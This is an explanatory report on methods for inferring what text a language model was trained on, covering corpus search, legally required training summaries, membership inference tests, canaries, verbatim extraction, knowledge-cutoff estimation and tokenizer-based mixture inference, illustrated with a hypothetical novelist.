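A developer may publish more text than it used. Ai2, quoted by Willison, describes a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens, from which it built the 5.9-trillion-token mix that trained Olmo 3. A page about Orrell may be in the pool but not in the mix, and a highly rated page could appear in the mix several times, so the investigator should search the mix rather than the pool.

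Later training stages also add text. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2 assistant, OLMoTrace covers 4,575 billion tokens from pretraining, 34 billion from a later stage called mid-training and 1.6 billion from post-training. A search of the pretraining corpus alone would miss a biography that the developers added near the end of training, when it may have had more effect. Even the combined index can undercount exposure. A page that the model trained on in both pretraining and mid-training may appear only once, because Liu, Blanton and colleagues left out mid-training sources that were already in the pretraining data.

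### A study of 100,000 physicists

In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) asked three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to profile 100,000 physicists from OpenAlex. The prompt gave only the physicist's name and asked for research areas, affiliations, collaborators and major contributions, or the reply "Not recognized". The researchers repeated each prompt five times and compared the profiles with the physicists' records.

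The study reports match rates of 14.4% for Claude, 10.4% for Gemini and 3.0% for GPT-4o. These can't be shares of all 100,000 physicists, because the study's tables put Claude's chance of recognising a physicist at 2.8% for men and 0.8% for women. They may be shares of the profiles the models wrote, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The models agreed more on physicists with over 10,000 citations. With controls for citations, publications and career stage, Claude recognised 2.3% of men and 1.5% of women, while about 1.1% of each had a Wikipedia page. Claude recognised 3.3% of physicists in North America and 0.8% of those in Asia. Some of the regional gap may come from shared names, since the prompt identified each physicist only by name and namesakes are especially common among researchers with East Asian names.

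Liu, Elekes and colleagues used Wikipedia to examine the role of training data. With the same controls, having a page was associated with recognition that was 10 percentage points higher for Claude, 11 for Gemini and 7 for GPT-4o. They also found 53 physicists whose pages appeared between the knowledge cutoffs they give for Claude 3 (October 2023) and Claude 3.5 (April 2024). These 53 were 27 percentage points more likely to be recognised than similar physicists (95% interval 17 to 37).

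This evidence is weaker than the researchers claim when they call it causal. People often get a Wikipedia page because they have won a prize or been in the news, which also adds text about them to many other sites. The published formula also compares how often Claude recognised the two groups, not how much recognition changed from one model to the next. If Claude 3 already recognised more of the 53, part of the gap existed before their pages did. The result is good evidence that the model recognises people with new Wikipedia pages more often, but the page itself may contribute much less than 27 points.

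Liu, Elekes and colleagues didn't search any training corpus. They suggest that later studies count each scientist's mentions in the training data of Olmo 2 and Pythia, then add or remove text to see whether recognition changes. That would separate the effect of a Wikipedia page from the effect of everything else written at the same time.

### What developers of closed models disclose

Closed models have no public index of their training data. Ruckdeschel and colleagues worry that offering one could expose even non-commercial projects to lawsuits. The public gets summaries instead, some of them required by law.

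The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to datos.gob.es (2025), Spain's open-data portal, the rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) covers the developer, the model, the types of data and their overall size. Developers that crawl the web must also list the domains that supplied the most text, normally the top 10%. If the newspaper that reviewed Orrell's novel is on the list, the review may be in the corpus, but the summary doesn't show which of the newspaper's pages survived filtering. The absence of her own website from the list means very little, because most domains are left out.

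California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post a general description of their datasets, including where the data came from, when they collected it and whether it contains personal information. If a developer says its data contains personal information, Orrell still can't tell whether any of it is about her. The collection dates are more useful, since she can use them to rule out pages published later.

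System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, usually describe training data in a paragraph or two. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists public web pages up to March 2025, data from other companies, contractors and consenting users, and synthetic text. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes filtering to reduce personal information. Neither card lets readers look up a person in the training data. But the March 2025 cutoff means that if Orrell had published nothing and had no web presence before then, Claude Opus 4 could not have learned about her from those web pages.

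## Testing whether a particular page was in the training data

A newspaper that reviewed *The Salt Ledger* may want to know whether a developer trained a closed model on its review. The model's knowledge of the novel can't settle this, since other pages give the same facts, and a good summary is hardly better evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) mentions authors who sued OpenAI and offered ChatGPT's summary of a book as evidence, but a model could write such a summary from Wikipedia and reviews without having trained on the book.

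Membership inference is a test of whether a particular text, in its exact wording, was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied it as a privacy risk, using hospital records among other data. The test relies on a model behaving slightly differently on examples from its training data than on new ones. If the training data is public, an investigator can search it directly, so these tests matter mainly for closed models.

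### What a hit is worth

Researchers call a text that was in the training data a member and any other text a non-member. A test gives each text a score, and a score past some threshold counts as a hit. The true-positive rate is the share of members that produce a hit, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that do. A looser threshold raises both. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

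Suppose a test has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If π is the probability beforehand that the review was in the training data, then after a hit it is

*P*(member | hit) = 0.05π / (0.05π + 0.01(1 − π))

If the page had a 50% chance of being in the training data before the test, a hit raises that to 83%. If it had a 5% chance, a hit raises that only to 21%, so about four in five such hits would be false alarms. A miss provides almost no evidence, lowering a 50% chance only to 49%.

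### Tests that use the model's probabilities

Three common tests need the probability that the model gives to each token of the page's text. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open-weight model, but many closed models return only text.

The simplest test uses the average loss over the text's *N* tokens:

loss(*x*) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Training lowers a model's loss on the training text, so a low loss on a page suggests that the page was in the training data. But some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. A publisher's biography full of stock phrases might have a lower loss than an unusual review, even if the model trained only on the review. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, try to correct for this by subtracting from each token's loss a multiple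 of the model's uncertainty before that token. A low loss is then stronger evidence where many continuations were plausible.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which looks only at the least likely tokens. If *E* is the number of tokens in the lowest *K*%, the score is

Min-K%(*x*) = (1/*E*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)

with the sum running over those tokens alone. The reasoning is that an unseen text usually has a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data has fewer. Take a ten-token sentence and *K* = 20, so that two tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05, the score is −2.65. If they are 0.01 and 0.002, it is −5.41, which points towards a non-member.

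The strongest of the three tests compares the model with reference models, some trained with the text and some without it. The investigator records each reference model's loss on the text and fits one bell curve to the losses of each group. If the model under test has loss ℓ, the score is

Λ(*x*) = *p*_in(ℓ) / *p*_out(ℓ)

where *p*_in and *p*_out are the heights of the two curves at ℓ. Suppose the loss on the review averages 2.80 for reference models trained with it and 2.90 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. A model with a loss of 2.75 then scores *e*¹, or about 2.7, which would turn even odds into a 73% probability of membership. This method, known as LiRA, allows for how predictable the text is, because both groups face the same text. It also means training dozens of language models.

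### A test that needs only generated text

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, designed a test for models that return no probabilities. It gives the model the first half of a text, asks for many continuations and compares each one with the real second half. The main measure is

coverage = words of the real ending inside a shared run of at least *L* words / words in the real ending

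For a 200-word review, the investigator would supply the first 100 words and might request 50 continuations. If one continuation shares two runs of words with the real ending, one of 12 words and one of 8, and *L* is 5, its coverage is 20/100, or 0.20. The investigator then combines the 50 values, for instance by taking the highest, and compares the result with a threshold. More continuations make the test more accurate, since the model may reproduce a memorised passage only occasionally.

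### How dates and style produced early successes

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need some texts that they know were in the training data and some that they know were not. WikiMIA, a popular set of such texts, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as included and articles from after 2023 as excluded. The two groups also differ in topic and style, so a program can tell them apart without using the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. It did far better than the best published test on that set. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) concludes that evaluations of this kind can't be trusted.

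Deduplication can cause a similar problem. If researchers remove held-out texts that overlap with the training data but don't remove duplicates within the held-out texts, repeated passages become more common in one group than in the other. Wang and colleagues report that on some sets with this flaw, word counts alone separated the two groups with an AUC of up to 0.86.

New papers still report high scores. In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of up to 0.996 using a model's attention patterns, which describe how strongly it connects each token with the others. That figure is for WikiMIA, so it may largely reflect the age of the articles. Ke and colleagues raised the average AUC by up to 3.5%, but they also used sets split by date.

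Hallinan and colleagues show that the choice of texts can greatly affect a test's results. Their coverage test had an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o on a set of texts split by date. When they compared old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles instead, the AUC fell to 0.57 and 0.55. They suggest that the test works less well on newer models. The Wikipedia results fit this, since the GPT-3.5 models scored 0.58 to 0.64, but on the set split by date those models scored only 0.65 to 0.68, well below GPT-4o.

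### What strong tests achieve under fair conditions

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by choosing members at random. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on parts of the web corpus C4, and used 128 of them in each test. LiRA clearly beat guessing, so membership inference can work on pretrained language models. But when they trained each model for a single pass over an amount of text suited to its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest.

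Repetition made training texts easier to detect. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. But even the highest-scoring texts were often not in the training data. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, 713 were in it, compared with about 500 expected from picking texts at random.

Tests that need less computation did worse in two studies from 2026. Wang and colleagues took a Pythia model partway through training and compared texts it had already been trained on with texts due later in the same shuffled order. None of their six tests, including plain loss and Min-K%, did significantly better than guessing on models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 tests on Olmo 2 models, using texts from inside and outside the training data that were matched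 for wording and, where possible, quality and date. The best average AUC was 0.68.

Their result is higher than it would be for most web pages, because curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text. One of the two best tests, which divides the loss by the text's size after compression, averaged only 0.59 on pretraining data. Shi and colleagues also found that mismatched groups could shift a test's AUC by up to 0.42, so a useless test could appear excellent.

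The most informative experiment so far is from October 2026. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for the smallest Olmo 2 model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and predictability, and inserted one from each pair at random. Ai2's released model had trained on the same data in the same order, except for those insertions, so it shows almost exactly how the rerun model would have behaved without them, which outsiders can't normally know.

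Training on a new document once made each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average, relative to the paired document that was left out. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85% of pairs. Comparing each document's loss in the model being tested and a comparison model gave an AUC of 0.767, but at a 1% false-positive rate the test caught only 3.8% of the documents that had been in the training data. Adjusting for noise in each document's score raised that to 8.8%. Tests without a comparison model had AUCs within 0.07 of guessing.

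The type of document mattered. With a separate threshold for each type, the unadjusted test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of full research papers. Copies mattered even more:

| Copies of a paper in training | Share caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The figures for repeated papers are rough, because each is based on about 100 pairs, but a much-reprinted text still appears far easier to detect than a review that appeared once. After Banaei and colleagues put both models through Ai2's full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell to about 0.70.

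### Why a hit does not prove that a developer used a page

In all these experiments, researchers could count false positives because they knew which texts the model had trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for a large commercial model, so a hit can't prove that its developer used a particular page. For the newspaper's review *x*, the rate that matters is

false-positive rate = *P*(test flags *x* | developer trained the model without *x*)

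Measuring the test's false positive rate would mean training the same model many times without the page. Outsiders don't know the full corpus or the exact training method, and they couldn't afford the training. They can only run the test on comparable pages that they know were not in the training data, which are very hard to find.

Pages published after the knowledge cutoff are certainly new to the model, but they differ from older pages in date and style. Some researchers therefore compare pages from just before and just after the cutoff. This doesn't help with a review published years earlier. It can also fail for recent pages, because a developer may have collected one source long before the others, as Ai2 did when it used an old copy of Wikipedia for Olmo 3.

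An author could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts. This can mislead, because the drafts may differ in quality and because publication changes what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter", because it would have learned the name from fan pages, news and encyclopedia articles.

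Similar pages can also cause false positives when nobody has quoted the text. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flag examples outside the training data that closely resemble ones in it. When Banaei and colleagues inserted thousands of research papers into the training data, papers that neither model had trained on also became more likely, by 0.042 per token in log-probability. The increase for the inserted papers was only 0.023 larger. A model that had trained on many other reviews of historical novels might therefore seem to have trained on the newspaper's review.

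A hit can still be evidence despite this objection, but its strength is unknown. In the earlier example, if the false-positive rate for this review were 5% instead of 1%, it would equal the true-positive rate, and a hit would not change the probability that the review was in the training data. Banaei and colleagues could avoid this problem only because Ai2 publishes its data and training recipe. With a model that open, an investigator can search the training data for the page instead.

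### Canaries

A publisher who plans ahead can get a sound false-positive rate. A canary is a random string or sentence published on purpose so that its later appearance in a model can be tested. Suppose the newspaper writes 1,000 random sentences, draws one by lot, adds it to a page and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the newspaper ranks all 1,000 by the model's loss. If the developer didn't train on the page, the published sentence is no more likely than any other to rank first, so

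*p* = 1/1,000 = 0.001

The probability that the sentence ranks among the top *k* of *n* by chance is at most *k*/*n*, so ranking tenth out of 1,000 would give *p* = 0.01. Because the sentence was drawn at random, the test doesn't require retraining the model or finding comparable pages. The bound holds even if the model behaves oddly on some of the sentences.

Zhang, Das and colleagues require that the draw be truly random and that the canary not influence other pages. A meaningless string that only crawlers read meets the second condition, but a witty sentence might not, because people might quote it. The newspaper would also be wise to deposit the full list with someone independent before publication, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing the winning string afterwards. A canary can't help with a review that a developer has already collected.

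The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the test can still miss a page that was in the training data. The canary string may never reach the model, or may affect it too little to detect. The researchers' example puts the string in a hidden part of the page's code, which a text extractor may discard.

Deduplication can also make a canary harder to detect. One exposure usually leaves little trace, so a publisher might put the same canary at the foot of 40 different articles. A developer who removes only near-identical pages would keep all 40 copies, but one who removes repeated paragraphs, as the makers of Dolma did, would keep just one. A first-place rank would still give *p* = 0.001, but the canary would be much less likely to rank first.

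A different canary on each page avoids this, because there are no copies to remove. The newspaper would draw each canary from a separate list and count how many rank in the better half of their lists. If the model wasn't trained on the pages, each canary has a 50% chance of ranking there, and the probability that at least 30 of 40 would is about 0.001. A count that high could therefore be convincing even if no single canary was. The result would apply to the newspaper's pages as a group.

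### Hidden marks in larger collections

Developers can also stop a model from repeating its training text word for word, which makes an ordinary canary harder to find in its answers. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by using a secret that never appears in the training data. The secret is a random prompt paired with a random response. They write passages so that training on them changes a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would, and they add only those passages to the dataset. The owner later enters the secret prompt and checks whether the tokens of the secret response are among the model's 20 most likely tokens at each step.

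With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token is in the top 20 with probability 20/49,136, or about 0.0004. If four independent one-token responses all are, the probability by chance is

(20/49,136)⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴

Bouaziz and colleagues used longer responses in a test on a model with 1.4 billion weights and reached *p* < 10⁻⁵⁵. Plain canaries left a stronger trace in their experiments, but they are easier for a developer to block.

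The method worked when the special passages made up as little as 0.001% of the training tokens. If it depends on that share rather than on the number of tokens, the equivalent in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be 150 million. The data's owner also has to know the model's design and tokenizer. The method therefore suits the owner of a very large dataset better than a novelist with a website.

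A publisher can watermark ordinary prose by secretly dividing the vocabulary in two and favouring words from one part. It can then test whether a model favours the same words. According to Zhang, Das and colleagues, the watermark can be detectable when only 5% of the training text carries it. Few publishers could supply 5% of a web-scale corpus, but 5% of a small post-training dataset may be realistic.

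### Testing many pages together

Weak evidence adds up when a newspaper wants to know whether a developer used its archive rather than one review. Banaei and colleagues calculated how many matched pairs it would take to detect training on a collection four times in five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If *d* is the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation, the number is roughly

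*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842)/*d*)²

where 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve for those two rates. With *d* = 0.71, *n* is about 12.3, so 13 pairs are enough. The quality of the comparison model makes a large difference:

| Comparison model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same data and order, without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
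| Published version from before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |

Outsiders could readily get only the last of these, and for most closed models not even that exists. It is just as important that the texts being compared are of the same kind. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 research papers that the model had never trained on with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers wouldn't help, because the difference between the two kinds of text doesn't average out. Collection tests therefore face the same objection as single-page tests unless the owner decided at random which pages to publish, and even then other sites may have quoted them.

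### Verbatim extraction

The most persuasive evidence for a page that is already public is a model that reproduces a long passage from it. The New York Times made this argument in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Zhang, Das and colleagues give a rough bound on the probability of a false alarm:

*p* ≲ number of prompts tried / number of equally plausible outputs

Suppose each token in a 50-token passage had two equally plausible options, giving 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages. If the newspaper tried 1,000 prompts and one produced its exact text, the bound would be about 10⁻¹². Real choices are not equally likely or independent, so this figure is only illustrative. It still shows why the passage should be long and unusual, and why the prompt should be short and not contain the answer. A list of Orrell's novels in order of publication would be unsuitable because any model that had learned the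 titles could write it.

Even an exact match identifies only the text, not the web page it came from. The model may have trained on a copy of the review on another site, or on another model's output that quoted it. The publisher's much-reprinted biography of Orrell would be easier to extract than the review but would reveal less about which page the developer used.

Failing to get a model to reproduce a passage is weak evidence that the page was absent from its training data. Hayes and colleagues took the training examples that their strongest test had correctly identified and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. Even for the easiest example, the model would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly.

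## Estimating the make-up of a whole corpus

Tests of single pages can't show how much of a corpus is in French, how much of it is code or when the developer stopped collecting. An investigator can estimate some of these proportions and dates without seeing the text. Sources of evidence include how well models recall carefully chosen groups of people, a model's tokenizer, the text it writes when given almost no prompt and the numbers it stores for rare tokens.

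### Comparing groups of people

Suppose an investigator suspects that the developer of model A collected more text about French journalists than the developer of model B did. The investigator picks 200 French and 200 US journalists who are about equally famous and asks both models about all of them. Model A recalls 60% of the French journalists and 70% of the US ones, while model B recalls 30% and 68%. Comparing the models on French journalists alone would include any general advantage that A has, so the investigator first subtracts each model's US result from its French one:

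(60 − 70) − (30 − 68) = −10 + 38 = 28 percentage points

This difference in differences cancels A's general advantage, along with anything that makes French journalists equally hard for both models. With 200 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 it would be about 26. (The true margins are probably smaller, because both models answer about the same people.)

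Percentage points can mislead when recall is close to 0 or 100%, so the odds are worth checking too. A's odds of recalling a French journalist are 0.64 times its odds of recalling a US one, while for B the figure is 0.20. A's figure is about 3.2 times B's, so the gap between them appears in odds as well as in percentage points.

The gap could still have a cause other than the amount of French text. Perhaps both corpora contain less about French journalists than about US ones, and B, as a smaller model, is worse at recalling people who are rarely mentioned. To test this, the investigator picks a group of less famous US journalists of whom A also recalls 60%. If B recalls only about 30% of them, it is worse at recalling obscure people in general. If it recalls about 55%, the gap is specific to the French group.

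The measure of fame also matters. Matching journalists on English Wikipedia page views equalises interest among English readers, so the French journalists will usually have more written about them in French than the US ones do. A's lead could therefore come from either French or English pages. Asking for facts that only French newspapers reported would help to show which.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* reports that, across its panel of 36 models, computer science faculty in the United States had an average recognition rate of 0.64, compared with 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India. The US figure comes from 206 people and the Chinese one from eight, although Li and Shi call the contrast firm and well sampled. India's figure probably comes from even fewer, since India is missing from their table of countries with at least eight faculty members. Namesakes may also explain part of the gap.

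Averages also differed between universities, from 0.78 for Stanford's 13 faculty members to 0.62 for the University of Michigan's 20. To find out whether citations explained such gaps, Li and Shi sampled researchers with between 500 and 30,000 citations. Those at MIT and Berkeley still did better than those at the University of California's San Diego and Irvine campuses. Li and Shi conclude that people at leading universities get more coverage in English-language newsletters, podcasts and tutorials. This is plausible, but nobody counted the coverage. The top of the citation range is also 60 times the bottom, so the groups may still have differed in citations.

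Region mattered much less for the study's 258 news events, for which page views measured attention directly. After adjustment for English Wikipedia views, events in most regions scored within 0.03 of events in Anglo-America and Oceania, the comparison group. Events in South and Southeast Asia scored 0.07 lower, about twice the standard error, but with six comparisons a gap of that size could be chance. If researchers resemble news events in this respect, the gaps between countries may largely reflect how much English-language attention people get.

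None of these averages describes one developer's corpus. A panel score of 0.33 could mean that every model recognises a third of the Chinese faculty. It could also mean that the 16 models from Chinese developers recognise half of them and the 20 Western models a fifth, because

(16 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.2) / 36 = 0.33

The first case would suggest that all the developers' corpora have similar gaps, and the second that Chinese developers collected data the others didn't. The study of 100,000 physicists is more useful here because it reports results for three models separately. Li and Shi published every model's answers, so an investigator could also redo their group comparisons for each model.

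### Finding where recall falls off

A model can't recall a novelist who first appeared in print after its developer stopped collecting text. An investigator can therefore list people who became known in each month, such as prize winners and new ministers, and look for the month in which recall drops. Suppose a model recognises 8, 7, 8, 2, 1 and 2 of the ten debut novelists it is asked about for each of six months. An algorithm can find the drop by choosing the breaks that minimise

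Σ (score − average of its stretch)² + *β* × number of breaks

where the penalty *β* discourages needless breaks. Without a break, the average is 4.7 and the squared differences add up to 55.3. With a break after the third month, the averages are 7.7 and 1.7, and the total is only 1.3. The break is therefore worth adding if *β* is below 54.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) applied an algorithm of this kind to answers about news. Its 1,713 questions covered events from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week, and each answer received a score from 0 to 2. Grok 4's scores fell in November 2024 and again in January 2025, close to its developer's stated cutoff of November 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave November 2023.

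Claude Sonnet 4 had breaks in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average score was 1.25 before the first break, 0.93 between the two and 0.05 after the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training data may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a smaller amount of newer text.

Two features of their results weaken that explanation. First, the share of questions the model refused rose from 28.7% to 46.8% at the February break. If refusals scored zero, the answers it did give averaged

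1.25 / (1 − 0.287) = 1.75 before the break, and 0.93 / (1 − 0.468) = 1.75 after it

so it became less willing to answer but was no less accurate when it did. Second, at least four other models, from Google, Mistral and Moonshot AI, had a break within a week of Claude's. Four developers are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same week. Perhaps the questions became harder at that point, or something changed in the news coverage that all four collected.

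Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, tested newer models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts made public between January 2023 and September 2026. They fitted a curve to accuracy over time, with a high level, a steady decline and a low level, and took the first month at the low level as the boundary. Four older models given the same questions stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, so later questions were no harder to guess. This comparison can't show whether later facts were less widely reported, because the older models were already guessing.

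Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, estimated when a model's knowledge ends by testing it on US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions with known dates. They left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They chose as the endpoint the last quarter in which the model's accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its 2015–2020 level.

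The measured dates sometimes differ from the stated ones by more than a year:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured date | Kind of fact | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | Economic figures | Qian and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | October 2023 | News | Pęzik and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | September 2023 | News | Pęzik and colleagues |
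| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Financial facts | Li, Wan and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Financial facts | Li, Wan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Financial facts | Li, Wan and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Financial facts | Li, Wan and colleagues |

Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest example of a model with several effective cutoffs. Its knowledge of news extended about two years later than its knowledge of economic figures. This may be because thousands of pages report a major event, while far fewer repeat the exact inflation rate for a given month.

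Claude Haiku 5.5's boundary also varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to August 2026 for economic policy. A late boundary doesn't always mean the developer used text from after the stated cutoff. When Li, Wan and colleagues resampled their questions, most estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fell between March 2026, the first full month after its stated cutoff, and June. The estimates for GPT-6 Astra hardly moved from June, so it may have trained on some text from after April.

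Asking models what they know is a poor substitute for these tests. GPT-5 correctly answered 76% of the questions that Qian and colleagues counted towards knowledge, but it claimed to know only 38% of the facts in their full set.

### Why sources have different cutoffs

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured cutoffs for separate sources within a corpus. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so it is low when a model predicts the text well. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

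Models trained on the Pile best matched Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy. The RedPajama models were trained on a copy from March 2023 but best matched versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. New web crawls had picked up old copies from other sites, and deduplication had missed many that differed only slightly. One Falcon model matched Wikipedia from around January 2020, even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site.

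This method needs the model's probabilities, but it works with about 100 articles. Its results suggest that a model trained on a recent copy of Wikipedia may still place Tamsin Orrell in Leeds after her move to Hull.

A drop in recall is hard to find for little-known people. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* compares models with cutoffs before and after the DeepSeek and GPT-5 reports, and even those with later cutoffs rarely recognised the people credited on them. An investigator should therefore date a corpus using people whom most models would recognise if they had been trained on the text.

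Recall can also decline before the cutoff. For the same number of page views, the panel recognised news events from 2023 less often than those from 2021, by 0.13, although nearly all of these events came before every model's cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, in retrospectives, court rulings and anniversary articles. A gradual decline over the last year or two before the cutoff may therefore mean that less had been written about those events by then, rather than that the developer changed what it collected.

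### Working backwards from a tokenizer

Tokenizers give more precise estimates of the languages in a collection of text, because most list letter combinations in order of how common they were. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, which for English are single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until it has as many tokens as the developer wants. If "t" and "h" are the most frequent pair, "th" becomes a token, and the next round might merge "th" and "e".

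In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase, Liu and colleagues used the order of the merges to estimate the mixture. At every step, the pair that the tokenizer merged must have been at least as frequent as any other. If *α*ᵢ is the share of category *i* in the text and *c*ᵢ(pair) is how often a pair occurs in a fixed amount of that category, then

Σ *α*ᵢ *c*ᵢ(merged pair) ≥ Σ *α*ᵢ *c*ᵢ(any other pair)

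Take a mixture of English and French, with *α* as the English share. One pair occurs 30 times per thousand bytes in English and 2 times in French. Another occurs 20 times in English and 24 times in French, and the tokenizer merged this second pair first. So

20*α* + 24(1 − *α*) ≥ 30*α* + 2(1 − *α*)

which simplifies to *α* ≤ 22/32, or about 69%. A later merge can provide a lower limit. If the tokenizer next merged the first pair ahead of one that occurs 10 times in English and 30 times in French, then

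30*α* + 2(1 − *α*) ≥ 10*α* + 30(1 − *α*)

and *α* is at least 28/48, or 58%. (This assumes that the earlier merge did not change the other counts.) Thousands of merges narrow the range much further.

The investigator has only samples of English and French, not the tokenizer's actual training text, so some inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore allowed violations and used linear programming to find the mixture with the smallest total violation. They tested this method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures of five languages, and the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. The error was larger, about 1.3 points, for mixtures of five kinds of mostly English text, such as books, web pages and code, because these kinds of text share most of their vocabulary.

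The samples also have to resemble the original text. When the researchers trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7. The estimates were still accurate enough to tell a corpus with 40% non-English text from one with 5%.

These were their estimates for some of the tokenizers in use in 2024:

| Tokenizer | Estimated training text |
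|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code, 3% non-English |
| GPT-4o | 39% non-English |
| Mistral NeMo | 47% non-English |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 39% English, 4% other languages |

All of these models are now old, and the estimates describe the text used to train the tokenizers, which may differ from the text used to train the models. For the first Llama, Meta reported that 82% of the pretraining data came from web crawls and 4.5% from books. The estimate from the tokenizer's merges was 11% web text and 23% books. Hayase and colleagues think Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. They also estimated between 7% and 26% books for every tokenizer they studied, including GPT-2's, although its developers had not deliberately included any. Perhaps all of those collections contained books, or perhaps the method misclassifies some other carefully edited prose as books.

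Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3 took its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so those reflect OpenAI's choice of text. Only the 27,744 merges that Meta added could reflect Meta's choice, and they suggest 48% non-English text and 30% code. A high share of French in a tokenizer is therefore at most a hint that the developer planned for French users, and the investigator would still need to test what the model recalls about French journalists.

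### Letting a model write with almost no prompt

In principle, a model that had learned its training text perfectly would produce each topic in proportion to that topic's share of the corpus. Drawing on a similar idea, Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 texts from 16 open-weight models. They prompted the models with 36 short openings, such as "Actually," or a few punctuation marks, and used another model to label the topics.

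The model families differed in what they wrote. OpenAI's gpt-oss models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama models favoured literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek models wrote about religion in 4.6% of texts, compared with less than 0.05% for gpt-oss. Qwen models produced many multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect this is because the models were trained on a lot of exam material.

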